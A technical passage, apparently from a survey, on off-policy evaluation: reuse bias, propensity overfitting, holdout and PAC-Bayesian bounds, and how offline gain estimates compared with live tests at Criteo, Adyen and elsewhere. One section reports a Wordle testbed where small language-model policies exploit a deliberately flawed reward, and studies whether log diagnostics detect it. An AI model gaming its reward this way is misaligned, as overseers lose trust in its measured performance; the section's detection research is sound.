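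A log of 10,000 records contains about 100 records of each alternative, each with weight 100. A candidate's estimated value is its number of rewarded records times 100 / 10,000, so 12 rewarded records give the correct value of 0.12. The number of rewarded records varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the highest number among the 20 candidates is about 19 on average. The candidate with that number has an estimated value of 0.19, an apparent gain of 57%. In more than 99% of logs, the highest-scoring candidate shows an apparent gain of at least 25%.

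A lower bound for a fixed policy does not prevent this mistake. If the logged average is 0.12, the 95% bound from the normal approximation is above zero for any candidate with at least 20 rewarded records. A candidate chosen in advance has that many in about 2% of logs, but the best of the 20 candidates does in about 35%. If the bound failed exactly 5% of the time for each candidate, it would fail for at least one of them in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of logs.

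A log 100 times as long would reduce the winner's average false gain to about 5%. But most learning algorithms choose among far more than 20 policies. An algorithm that picks one of two actions for each of 20 groups of users chooses among 2²⁰ policies, or about a million.

How serious reuse bias is depends partly on whether a single policy is best. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, note that if a reasonably simple class of policies has a single best member, the usual normal interval becomes valid as the log grows, even when the same records are used for learning and evaluation. This does not hold in general when several policies tie for best, as all 20 do here. Such ties are plausible in practice, for example when no treatment works for some patients.

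### Propensity overfitting

A learning algorithm can also raise the IPS estimate by exploiting the importance weights, without learning anything about rewards. Suppose 1,000 users each appear once in a log, the system gave each of them one of ten actions at random, and every action earns a click 12% of the time. All policies are then equally good. But a flexible algorithm can memorise which action each user received and choose it again. This makes every weight 10 and the estimated click rate about 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, which is a 900% gain over the logging policy and above the maximum possible rate of 100%.

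With the −1/0 coding, the algorithm gets the highest estimated value by avoiding every logged action, because all the weights are then zero and so is the estimate. The logging policy's average is −0.88.

This failure is called propensity overfitting. It can be detected from the mean weight on the training records, which should be near 1 but is 10 with the first coding and 0 with the second. On fresh records, the expected mean weight is 1.

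Under SNIPS, the policy that repeats every logged action has a value equal to the logged average, so its false gain becomes zero. An additive baseline set to the logged average has the same effect. In their 2023 paper on guarantees for learned policies, Sakhi and colleagues warn against a baseline that makes every shifted cost zero or positive, because the algorithm can then lower its estimated cost by avoiding the logged actions.

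Neither remedy prevents an algorithm from fitting rewards that were high by chance. A policy that repeats the logged action only for users who clicked, and chooses a different action for everyone else, has a SNIPS value of 1.

### Holding out records

The simplest fix is to split the log at random, as high-confidence policy improvement does, and use one part to choose the policy and the other to compute the lower bound. Every bound in the previous section then applies, because the policy was chosen without using the second part. In the example with 20 alternatives, the winner's expected gain on fresh records is zero. On a fresh log of the same length, the winner would pass the 95% bound about 2% of the time, like any candidate chosen in advance.

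Splitting the log leaves fewer records for training and for testing. In the two-action example, a policy that always plays B needs about 104,000 test records for an 80% chance of approval under the normal approximation, plus the training records.

If a team tests several candidates on the held-out part, the Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false approval below δ by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each bound has an error rate of 0.0025, and the multiplier of the standard error rises from 1.645 to 2.807. In the example with no real gains, the chance of approving any of the 20 falls from 35% to about 0.3%. A good candidate then needs about 224,000 records to pass, up from 104,000.

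The correction covers only candidates that the team finalized before looking at the test results. If the team adjusts the policy after seeing a result and tests again on the same records, those records have become training data.

Choosing the best of several candidate policies is easier than certifying that one of them improves on the logging policy. To choose, Sakhi and colleagues estimate each candidate's value with logarithmic smoothing and pick the candidate with the highest estimate. The margin in their bound is the same for every candidate, so this candidate also has the highest lower bound. They prove that its value is close to the best candidate's, and the proof requires the logging policy to support only the best candidate's actions. The guarantee is tighter when the best candidate is similar to the logging policy, but it does not show that the chosen policy beats the logging policy,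 since all the candidates may be worse.

### Splitting the reward model or the policy

A doubly robust estimate uses a reward model, which may also have been trained on the records it is applied to. The standard precaution is cross-fitting, in which the analyst divides the log into parts (folds) and predicts the rewards in each fold with a model trained on the other folds. Li tested whether this also removes reuse bias when the policy was learned from the same records.

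Cross-fitting the reward model made the bias worse in all eight settings where the true effects were known and the plain doubly robust estimate was clearly too high. Policy-level splitting worked much better. In this method, the analyst also relearns the policy for each fold from the other folds and evaluates it only on the held-out fold.

| Setting | Overestimate by the plain doubly robust estimate | Effect of cross-fitting the reward model | Effect of splitting at the policy level |
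|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic data | 23.6% | Bias 36% larger | Bias 92% smaller |
| Children's health data with simulated effects | 6.9% | Bias 18% larger | Bias 69% smaller |
| Six further simulations on the same children's data | 5.9% to 39.4% | Bias 16% to 27% larger | Bias 58% to 82% smaller |

Cross-fitting fails because the luck is in the rewards of the records used to select the policy. Suppose the winner among the 20 alternatives has 19 rewarded records out of 100. A model trained on these records predicts 0.19 and needs no correction. A model trained on other records might correctly predict 0.12, but the importance-weighted correction then adds the 0.07 by which the observed rewards exceed that prediction, so the estimate is again 0.19.

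Cross-fitting increased the bias in Li's results because of where the flexible models overfitted. A model trained on the evaluation records overpredicted mainly where the logged action matched the policy's choice. In the doubly robust formula, an overprediction on such a record lowers the estimate, because the correction subtracts the overprediction multiplied by a weight of at least 1. The overfitting therefore offset part of the reuse bias, and cross-fitting removed that offset. Li found that the size of the effect depends on the data and the learning method. In a variant with different models for the policy and the rewards, cross-fitting increased the bias on four of five datasets and made almost no difference on the fifth.

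However, policy-level splitting trains a separate policy for each fold on only part of the log, so the average estimates how well the learning procedure does, not the value of the one policy trained on the whole log. Li also measured how close the result comes to that policy's value and found that splitting removed 89% of the error on the synthetic data and 69% on the children's data. To certify one specific policy, a team still needs records that were not used to train it, or a bound that accounts for the search for that policy.

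The evidence is narrow, since seven of the eight settings use the same children's background data and differ only in the simulated responses. In three randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the plain estimate was not too high. Li still advises against trying to detect the bias first, and recommends splitting the policy whenever it was learned from the same outcomes used to evaluate it.

### Penalties for distance from the logging policy

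The other repair uses every record for both learning and checking, with a wider margin that covers all the policies the algorithm could have chosen. An early approach in this direction was counterfactual risk minimisation, due to Swaminathan and Joachims. It subtracts a penalty from the estimate and looks for the policy with the highest value of

(1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ − λ · √(V̂/n),

where V̂ is the variance of the weighted rewards in the log. The penalty discourages policies that depend on a few records with large weights. It comes from a genuine bound for a whole class of policies, but that bound contains a measure of the size of the class that nobody can compute in practice, so λ takes its place.

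Sakhi and colleagues criticise this substitution because the guarantee no longer holds when λ is chosen freely. They cite experiments in which the method produced policies worse than the logging policy. In practice, an analyst trains one policy for each of several values of λ and compares them on held-out records, using the same noisy estimators that the penalty was meant to make safe.

In the example with 20 alternatives, a penalty of 1.645 standard errors does not change which candidate wins. The candidate with the most rewarded records also has the largest standard error, but its estimate exceeds the others' estimates by more than the extra penalty.

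### PAC-Bayesian guaranteed improvement

For a finite number m of policies, the Bonferroni correction gives a bound that holds for all of them at once by replacing ln(1/δ) in the margin with ln(m/δ) = ln m + ln(1/δ). Most learning algorithms choose from infinitely many policies, so ln m is infinite. PAC-Bayesian bounds replace ln m with a term that depends on how far the learned policy has moved from a starting point.

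To define this penalty, Sakhi and colleagues describe a policy as a random mixture of simple decision rules. For each context, the system draws a rule from a distribution Q and takes the action the rule prescribes. They prove that any policy can be written this way. The analyst fixes a second distribution P, the prior, before seeing the log. The penalty for the learned policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on rules that are unlikely under P. If P is uniform over m rules and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the penalty is ln m.

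The logging policy serves as the prior. This is valid because it existed before the log, and useful because policies similar to it have a small KL divergence from it. In the two-action example, the prior gives the rule "play B" probability 0.01. The KL divergence is about 0.004 for a policy that plays B 2% of the time and ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 for a policy that always plays B.

One of the paper's two bounds applies to IPS with every propensity below a threshold τ raised to τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lower bound on the learned policy's value is

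LB(π) = max over λ > 0 of [exp(τλV̂(π) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n) − 1] / (τ(e^λ − 1)),

where V̂(π) is now the estimated value. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all policies simultaneously. In a very long log, the term divided by n disappears, and a small λ then gives a bound close to the estimate itself. The guaranteed improvement is

GI(π) = LB(π) − V(μ),

where V(μ) is the logging policy's value. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest guaranteed improvement. If that figure is positive, the team deploys the policy, and otherwise it keeps the logging policy and continues collecting data. Dividing GI by V(μ) gives a lower bound on the relative gain that remains valid after the search.

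In the two-action example, the guaranteed improvement of always playing B has an even chance of being positive after about 435,000 records, five times as many as the best bounds need for a fixed policy. The penalty of 4.6 accounts for less than half of the increase, and most of the rest comes from the factor 2√n inside the logarithm. The later PAC-Bayesian version of logarithmic smoothing lacks that factor and needs about 224,000 records. Holding out half the log would take 176,000 records here, 88,000 for the test and 88,000 for training, though the comparison depends on how many records the learning itself needs.

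### How often the guarantee was positive

Sakhi and colleagues tested their bounds on four classification datasets turned into logs, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The logs had 29,444 to 153,700 records and 10 to 101 possible actions. They trained the logging policy on a separate 5% of the data and varied it from uniformly random to sharply peaked. They set the permitted error rate at 5%.

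An older PAC-Bayesian bound by London and Sandler never certified an improvement, and on some datasets it did not exclude the worst possible value. The bound given above certified an improvement in most settings. It sometimes failed to do so when the logging policy was sharply peaked, notably on a dataset of clothing images and one of handwritten characters.

The paper's other bound subtracts a baseline of one half from the rewards, which then lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This lowers the largest squared reward from 1 to 0.25, which reduces the variance term in the bound. Raising small propensities no longer guarantees an underestimate, so the bound includes an extra term for the possible bias. This version certified an improvement in every setting.

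The bounds that guaranteed the highest values also produced the policies with the highest actual values on test data, where the true labels were available. But these tests leave room for large improvements, since a uniformly random policy with ten labels is right only 10% of the time. Detecting a gain of a few percent in a website's low click rate would require much longer logs.

A bound can be valid for all policies and still be useless for learning. Aouali and colleagues give the example of an estimator that assigns every policy the worst possible value, which is always a correct lower bound but cannot rank policies. They therefore derive bounds that limit the estimate's error in both directions. The learned policy's value then falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the error bound at the best policy, so the estimate needs to be precise only there. The lower bound is enough to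 certify a policy, but how good that policy is likely to be depends on the upper bound.

### Changing the policy only where the evidence is clear

The methods so far accept or reject a learned policy as a whole. But a policy may be clearly better in some contexts and not clearly better in others, and copying the old policy in the uncertain contexts makes the improvement easier to certify. Suppose B is better than A in a tenth of contexts and equally good elsewhere. Playing B only in that tenth gives the same true improvement as always playing B, but the unchanged contexts add no noise, so certifying the improvement takes roughly a tenth as many records.

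Sawarni and colleagues build such policies for problems with two actions. Their algorithm uses half the training records to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all policies that score nearly as well. It makes a version of each of these policies that abstains in contexts where the policy disagrees with the top one. It then uses the other half of the training records to choose among these versions, with a small bonus for abstaining. A larger bonus leads to more abstention.

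The method produces one candidate policy for each of several bonuses and replaces every abstention with the logging policy's decision. It then tests the candidates on held-out records, using Bonferroni-corrected lower bounds on their relative gain, and returns the first candidate whose bound is above zero. If none passes, it keeps the logging policy.

In simulations using only synthetic data, with five bonuses and a permitted error rate of 5%, the procedure kept false approvals at or below that rate over more than 2,000 repetitions. With 1,000 records or more, it found improvements more often than both the high-confidence policy improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues and a test of the single policy with the highest estimate. With 500 records or fewer, testing that single policy worked better. The bound uses the normal approximation, so the error rate may be higher when weights are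 very large.

### Choosing how far to move from the old policy

Some policies have a single setting that controls how far they are from the logging policy. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that generates N answers to each prompt, after which a separate scoring model selects the highest-scoring answer. With N = 1, the policy is the original model, which produced the log. A larger N raises the selected answer's score but may lower its accuracy if the scoring model is imperfect.

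Evaluating a new N normally requires the probability of each logged answer, which many commercial models do not reveal. The paper avoids this by using ranks. If no two answers have the same score, the importance weight of a logged answer is

w = N · F^(N−1),

where F is the share of the model's answers to that prompt that score lower. The analyst can estimate F by generating more answers. The weight can be as large as N, and the mean squared weight is about N/2. In a log of 3,973 mathematics prompts, the effective sample size fell to about 25 at N = 256.

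The safe rule computes a lower bound on the improvement over N = 1 for every candidate N, selects the N with the highest bound, and uses N = 1 if no bound is positive. To make the bounds hold simultaneously, the paper simulates how the errors of all the candidates vary together, which gives narrower margins than the Bonferroni correction when their estimates are strongly correlated. In large logs, the rule chooses a harmful N with probability at most α, here 5%.

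The table shows results for the model Qwen3.5-4B over 100 simulated logs. With OASST as the scoring model, N = 1 was the best choice, so the ideal rule would always fall back. With Skywork, larger values of N helped. A choice counts as harmful if it lowered accuracy on separate test prompts.

| Rule for choosing N | Harmful choices, OASST | Change in accuracy, OASST (points) | Change in accuracy, Skywork (points) |
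|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | 100% | −1.50 | +3.11 |
| Highest IPS estimate | 77% | −0.84 | +2.57 |
| Highest doubly robust estimate | 73% | −0.82 | +2.91 |
| Safe rule with IPS | 1% | 0.00 | +0.38 |
| Safe rule with doubly robust estimate | 14% | −0.19 | +2.23 |

Choosing the highest estimate did harm in about three-quarters of the logs, even though both estimators are nearly unbiased for any fixed N. The safe rule did harm much less often, but with the doubly robust estimate it still did so in 14% of logs, above the intended 5%. The doubly robust estimate's intervals were too narrow where the effective sample size was small. At N = 256, its nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 85% of the time, compared with 94% for IPS. When N could be as high as 512, the harm rate rose to 33% with the doubly robust estimate and stayed at 1% with IPS.

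The Skywork column shows the cost of caution. The wide IPS intervals protected against harm but gave up most of the available gain.

### Logs collected while the policy was changing

Many companies retrain a policy, deploy it, collect new records and retrain on everything so far. Later records then come from policies that depend on earlier ones, and the team repeats the check in every round. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, extend the PAC-Bayesian approach to this case. Each record keeps the propensity of the policy that was live when the system logged it. If N is the total number of records so far, a policy's value is at least

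smoothed estimate − [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / (λN).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every policy and in every round. The proof uses Ville's inequality, as the betting certificates do, so the error rate does not accumulate over rounds. The prior and λ must stay fixed from the start. A policy's penalty therefore still depends on its distance from the prior, normally the first logging policy, even after the live policy has moved far from that prior.

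Whitehouse and colleagues consider experiments that shift traffic toward the better treatments as results arrive. They estimate the value of policy improvement, which is the difference in value between the best policy in a class and a fixed baseline. Their method goes through the records in order. For each one, it learns a policy from the earlier records, evaluates that policy on the current record with importance weights, and subtracts the baseline's weighted reward. The method uses nearly every record for both learning and evaluation, but never evaluates a policy on a record it was learned from. To save computation, the analyst can relearn the policy only after each batch of records.

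The resulting interval is valid in large samples even if several policies tie for best. It also remains valid if the probabilities of assigning inferior treatments shrink toward zero during the experiment, as long as they shrink more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of records so far. If the lower bound exceeds the cost of building a policy, learning one is worthwhile. However, the interval is for the best policy in the class, and the policy a team learns may be worse.

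The researchers applied the method to an experiment on job assistance programmes for refugees and local jobseekers in Jordan. When they dropped the original analysis's assumption of a unique best policy, the estimated benefits of personalised assistance were generally smaller, but they still found that personalisation improved employment outcomes among Syrian refugees.

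## How offline gain estimates have compared with measured results

The guarantees above depend on support, correct propensities and the absence of hidden causes, and an analyst can rarely confirm all three from the log. A live test doesn't need them, because it measures the learned policy's reward directly. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to that field, notes that researchers have often found little or no correlation between offline and live comparisons. That observation covers all kinds of offline metrics, including ones much cruder than importance weighting.

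### Advertising at Criteo

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) uses 39 live tests from the advertising company Criteo, with a few hundred billion recommendations in total. In each test, one group of users saw product rankings from the production policy and another saw rankings from a new policy. The live gain is the difference in clicks between the groups. The researchers estimated the offline gain by reweighting only the production group's records.

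There are so many possible rankings that the weights can be extremely large. The company usually wants to detect gains of about 1%. In one test, the weight limit had to be below about 100 to keep the noise under that level, but above 10²³ to guarantee an equally small bias. The researchers left out unclipped estimates because their intervals would never have supported a decision in either direction. They clipped the weights at 100 and looked for ways to correct the bias.

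SNIPS with clipped weights is one such repair. It assumes that the decisions affected by clipping earn as much as the rest, which fails if the new policy mainly changes what one group of users sees. In the paper's example, registered customers are 10% of users and earn 10 each under the old policy and 12 under the new one, while everyone else earns 1 under both. The average value rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If clipping removes 30% of the weight among registered customers and none elsewhere, the estimate is

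(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 1.8,

which turns a gain of about 11% into a loss of about 6%. Normalising the weights separately within each group gives the correct 2.1. Criteo tried this with groups of similar predicted value, and then with a separate correction for every context.

| Estimator, with weights clipped at 100 | Correlation with live gain | Offline improvements confirmed live | Live improvements missed offline |
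|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 28% | 64% |
| SNIPS | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 47% | 33% |
| SNIPS within groups | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 53% | 28% |
| Separate correction for each context | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 56% | 16% |

The ranges come from resampling the tests and cover the middle 80% of results. Clipped IPS consistently underestimated the new policies' performance, as expected when rewards cannot be negative. Even with the best estimator, only a little over half of the policies that looked better offline were better in the live test. The others were worse or showed no clear difference.

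Noise in the live results caused part of the disagreement, so even a perfect estimator would not reach a correlation of 1. But the comparison was easier than normal use because the log and the live test came from the same period, so users could not have changed in between.

### Payments at Adyen

*Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) reports much closer agreement. Adyen processes card payments, and its system adjusts the details of a payment to make the bank more likely to approve it. The production policy takes the action with the highest predicted success, except on a share of traffic, where it explores at random. Only this exploration traffic has usable propensities, so the estimates rely on it. For every live test completed over a year, Egg compared the live metric with an offline estimate.

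The correlation was above 0.8 every week for IPS and SNIPS. It was close to zero for the doubly robust estimate and negative for a reward model used alone. Egg attributes the success of IPS to scale, since most of the variance in IPS disappeared after about a million transactions.

These correlations do not show how often the estimates had the right sign. The paper does not give the number of tests, the gain of any single policy or an interval. If every offline estimate were three points too high, the correlation could still be perfect, but every policy with a true loss of less than three points would look like an improvement. Egg also seems to have correlated the policies' values rather than their gains. If approval rates varied from 70% to 95% across tests, the estimates could follow them closely and still fail to identify the better of two policies in the same test.

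The result for the doubly robust estimate is puzzling. With correct propensities and unclipped weights, the estimate differs from IPS only by a term that averages to zero, however bad the reward model is, so the two should agree in a long log. A poor reward model can add noise, which is close to Egg's explanation, but incorrect or clipped weights could also cause the gap. Egg leaves the question for further work.

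*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much engagement Netflix would lose by removing rows of titles from its homepage. Across 11 live tests, a self-normalised estimate explained 82% of the variation in the measured effects. We would normally expect removing content to reduce engagement, so these tests are better evidence that the estimate can predict the size of an effect than its sign. They also measured the effect of removing content, not of deploying a learned policy. The researchers tried several estimators before choosing this one, and if they used the same 11 tests to choose, the 82% figure would overstate the agreement.

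### A short-video platform

Jeunen and Ustimenko ran 14-day live tests of two learned policies on a video platform with over 160 million monthly users. The policies set the weights the recommender uses to combine several objectives into one ranking. One policy was trained to maximise a lower bound on its own value, and the other a lower bound on its difference from the production policy. The table gives 95% intervals for the change relative to production, corrected for the number of metrics.

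| Metric | Trained on own value (6.4 million users) | Trained on the difference (14.8 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.14% to +0.32% |
| Engaging users | −0.12% to +0.12% | 0.00% to +0.19% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | −0.04% to +0.06% |

Both policies learned from the log increased the reward they were trained for. The paper gives no offline gain for either policy, so the size of the improvement cannot be compared with a forecast. The test also doesn't establish that training on the difference works better, because the midpoints of the two reward intervals differ by about 0.08 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 0.15 points if the tests were independent.

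The reward is itself a learned metric, designed to need fewer users to detect changes relevant to the platform's main goal. Neither test found a clear change in retention.

### Policies that never reach a live test

None of these studies reports how often the offline estimate and the live result had the same sign. Criteo's 56% comes closest, but it covers only policies that looked better offline. Any such figure also depends on which policies a company chooses to test live. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) notes that these are usually only the few that pass offline screening. Adyen also screens its policies this way.

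Suppose the true gains of a team's candidates follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1%, and the estimates add independent errors with the same distribution. The estimate then has the right sign for 75% of candidates. If the team tests only candidates with a positive estimate, 75% of the tested policies are improvements, so the record of live tests shows the same accuracy. But the only mistakes this record includes are policies that were wrongly estimated to be improvements. It leaves out the quarter of real improvements that had a negative estimate, because the team never tested them.

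Selection also lowers the correlation between estimated and true gains, which in this example is 0.71 among all candidates but 0.52 among the tested ones. The tested policies have an average estimated gain of 1.13% and an average true gain of 0.56%. An unbiased estimator therefore looks less accurate and more optimistic in live tests than it is for candidates in general.

The Criteo paper and Egg both treat a missed improvement as worse than a useless live test, because a live test reveals that a policy is bad, whereas a good policy that has been discarded is not recovered. Criteo's 16% figure for missed improvements covers only policies already chosen for testing. More of these policies improved results than worsened them, so earlier checks had probably removed many weak candidates. To learn how many improvements its filter discards, a company would have to run live tests on a random sample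 of rejected policies.

In a simulation, researchers can run every policy, so this problem does not arise. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated multi-step environments and measured each policy's true value with 10,000 runs. No estimator was best everywhere, but self-normalised weighting was usually more accurate than the unbiased form.

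### A Wordle testbed

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a hidden word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the correct place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The experimenter used a deliberately flawed reward that gives more credit for yellow tiles than green. Good players normally score well on it, but a policy can also raise its score by collecting yellow tiles instead of solving the puzzle quickly.

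The log contains 2,000 games by policy A, which was trained to play well, with 15% random exploration over 156 allowed words. Policy A scored 0.396. The table compares each policy's estimated score under the flawed reward with the score it earned when it played. It gives the effective sample size as a share of the 2,000 games.

| Policy | Effective sample size | SNIPS estimate | Unnormalised estimate | Measured score |
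|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant of A | 64% | 0.397 | 0.395–0.413 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed reward without learning to exploit it | 48% | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.382 |
| Degraded player | 12% | 0.365 | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| Harmless improver | 3% | 0.492 | 0.444 | 0.492 |
| Mild exploiter | 0% | 0.321 | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| Exploiter that solves more puzzles | 0% | 0.507 | 0.194 | 0.524 |
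| Exploiter that rarely solves puzzles | 0% | 0.525 | 0.250 | 0.525 |

The experimenter decided in advance to trust only estimates with an effective sample size of at least 5%, or 100 games. The first three policies met this threshold, and their SNIPS estimates were within about 0.015 of the measured scores. Only the degraded player tests whether the estimate gets the sign of the change right, with an estimated change of −8% and a measured change of −10%. The other two policies' scores differed from A's by no more than the variation between repeated measurements.

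SNIPS was accurate for three of the four policies below the threshold. For the fourth, the mild exploiter, it estimated a loss of 19% when the measured result was a gain of 12%. An effective sample size that rounds to 0% means fewer than ten games, so the estimate is close to the average score of a few logged games, and some of the accurate estimates are probably luck. The unnormalised estimates for the other two exploiters were less than half the measured scores, as is usual when overlap is very weak.

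The threshold also excluded the harmless improver, the best player in the table. A low effective sample size doesn't show whether a policy's departure from the log is an improvement. The experimenter tested this more directly by adjusting the harmless variant until its weights varied about as much as those of the exploiter that solves more puzzles. None of the six diagnostics computed from the log met the preset criterion for detecting exploitation itself.

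Another measure looked more promising: the share of a policy's guesses that A would make almost only through random exploration. This share was at most 5% for the harmless policies, 12% for the degraded player and 15% to 16% for the exploiters. The experimenter does not regard the measure as a detector, because a policy could exploit the reward with ordinary guesses.

An accurate estimate would not have prevented a bad choice here. The exploiter with the higher solve rate raised the flawed reward by 32% and solved 64.5% of puzzles, compared with 58% for A. But it took longer to solve them, and its score on a measure that rewards quick solutions fell from 0.256 to 0.207.

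The estimates come from a single random seed, and all the exploiters targeted the same flawed reward. The exploiters learned by imitating a scripted player, after seven attempts to produce exploitation through reinforcement learning had failed. Part of the collapse in effective sample size comes from multiplying weights over several guesses, which would not happen in a one-step decision.

Measured results can also be misleading. An earlier policy seemed to be an exploiter because its score for quick solutions fell by 0.051. When the same training was repeated twice, the score changed by −0.002 and +0.002, and the experimenter withdrew the result.

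### Chess puzzles

Some studies report an offline gain without a live test to compare it with. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on a year of Chess.com records, covering 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million users. The site draws each puzzle at random from those rated within 200 points of the user, and shifts this range down after failures, so the propensities are known. The reward is the share of correct moves multiplied by exp(0.002 × (puzzle rating − user rating)), which gives more credit for harder puzzles.

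The researchers trained on 90% of users and evaluated on the rest, which avoids reuse bias. They applied IPS to 32 puzzles per user, weighting each choice separately and keeping every weight between 0.1 and 10.

| User's puzzle rating | Chess.com's policy | Learned policy, estimated | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 ± 0.5 | 57.4 ± 1.5 | +240% |
| 600–1000 | 19.5 ± 0.4 | 39.2 ± 2.9 | +101% |
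| 1000–1500 | 15.3 ± 0.4 | 16.0 ± 1.4 | +5% |
| Above 1500 | 13.5 ± 0.2 | 13.6 ± 0.9 | +1% |

The ranges are 95% intervals. For users rated below 1500, the paper puts the overall gain at roughly 110%.

Raising small weights to 0.1 can inflate the estimate by at most a tenth of the logged return. That is too little to explain the gains among beginners, but enough to produce the small gains in the two higher groups, whose intervals overlap anyway.

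The estimate for the lowest group, 57.4, has a different problem, as it appears to exceed the highest possible return. The site's stated range allows puzzles rated up to 200 points above the user, and solving one perfectly earns exp(0.4), or about 1.49. If the returns are plain sums over 32 puzzles, the maximum is about 47.7. The bias from raising small weights could add at most 1.7, for a total of 49.4. Either the site served harder puzzles than its rule allows, or the weights are too large on average. A SNIPS estimate, which normalizes the weights, would show how much of the gain remains.

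Even a correct figure would not measure learning, because the reward is success on the current puzzle, not later improvement. Weighting each choice separately also keeps the user histories from the old policy, so it estimates the effect of changing one puzzle at a time, not of following the new policy for weeks. Language models trained to imitate expert judges rated the new policy's puzzles as more fun, with no significant difference in quality. Nie and colleagues call those ratings preliminary and say direct human evaluation is still needed.

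### Health coaching

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) provides much thinner evidence. Seven students used a language-model coach that could search the web, run code or send email, and they rated 280 of its replies. The system had not recorded action probabilities, so the researchers estimated them and then compared four simple rules for when the coach should use a tool.

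Of the four rules compared, always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the order depends on how the study combines different rewards. On a simpler score for successful tool use and engagement, never using a tool did better, at 0.328 against 0.229 for always using one. The study did not compare the rules with the coach that produced the log, so it does not provide a relative gain.

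Ozolcer and Bae stress that always using tools appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. Compared with never using tools, it lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.436 for this group and raised it by 0.525 for users with high literacy and low confidence. But the study had only seven people in four groups, fewer than two per group on average, so one person's habits could account for either result. The intervals come from resampling conversations, and because the same few people supplied all of them, the intervals understate the uncertainty about new users. The estimates are too uncertain to choose a rule for either group, but they are a reason to examine these groups separately in a larger trial.

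## What a negative estimate shows

A negative relative gain is often not evidence that the learned policy would do harm. Three different results can look like "no gain": an interval for the gain that lies wholly below zero, an interval that includes zero, and a negative figure with no interval.

Whether an estimate of −17% is evidence of harm depends on its interval. An interval from −20% to −5% is evidence of harm if the assumptions behind it hold, but one from −60% to +40% leaves both a large loss and a large improvement possible.

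### Certifying harm

Certifying harm requires an upper confidence bound below zero, so failing to certify an improvement is not enough. Many policies cannot be certified as either better or worse than the logging policy. Wang proved that when some of a policy's actions are missing from the log, it may be impossible to certify an improvement even if the policy is better and more records are collected.

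Certifying harm takes as much data as certifying improvement. Suppose B in the two-action example earns a reward 10% of the time instead of 15%. Always playing B is then about 17% worse than the logging policy. Under the normal approximation, the 95% upper bound has an even chance of falling below zero after about 68,000 records. For an exact certificate, the gambler in the betting method can bet against the learned policy, and each record then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 − λ(w − 1)r. With the best fixed stake, wealth reaches 20 after roughly 171,000 records.

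A log of 1,000 records is far too short for this. The lowest possible estimate is −100%, which occurs when no B record earned a reward. But even if the expected number of rewarded B records were three, 5% of logs would contain none. An expected number of three would mean a policy value of 0.30, so an estimate of −100% is compatible with a true gain of +150%.

The normal approximation understates this uncertainty. When no B record earned a reward, all the variation in the log comes from the A records, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.14 to −0.10. This interval is entirely below zero, yet it occurs in 22% of logs when B's true reward rate is 0.15 and the policy is better.

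Missing support causes a similar error in long logs. Because IPS counts missing actions as earning nothing, an upper bound built on it may be too low when rewards are zero or positive. Bottou and colleagues correct the upper end. They set every weight above a chosen limit to zero, estimate the value from the remaining records, and then add the most that the excluded decisions could have earned:

upper end = clipped estimate + M · (1 − mean clipped weight) + allowance for noise,

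where M is the largest possible reward. In the variant where a rule forbids B in 30% of contexts, the uncorrected gain settles at −13%, and in a long enough log its interval lies wholly below zero. The corrected upper end for the policy's value is 0.105 + 0.30 = 0.405, more than three times the logged average.

### How much a minus sign is worth

Knowing only that an estimate is negative is stronger evidence of a worse policy when worse policies produce negative estimates much more often than better ones do. The table compares two cases of always playing B, which is better than the logging policy when B's reward rate is 0.15 and worse when it is 0.10.

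| Records in the log | Negative estimates if the policy is better | Negative estimates if the policy is worse | Factor by which a minus sign shifts the odds toward "worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 72% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 74% | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | under 1% | 97% | over 100 |

If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a negative estimate from 1,000 records raises the probability that the policy is worse from 50% to about 57%. The size of the negative estimate adds little information. An estimate of −17%, from one rewarded B record, shifts the odds by a factor of 1.1, and the lowest possible estimate, −100%, shifts them by a factor of about 1.65.

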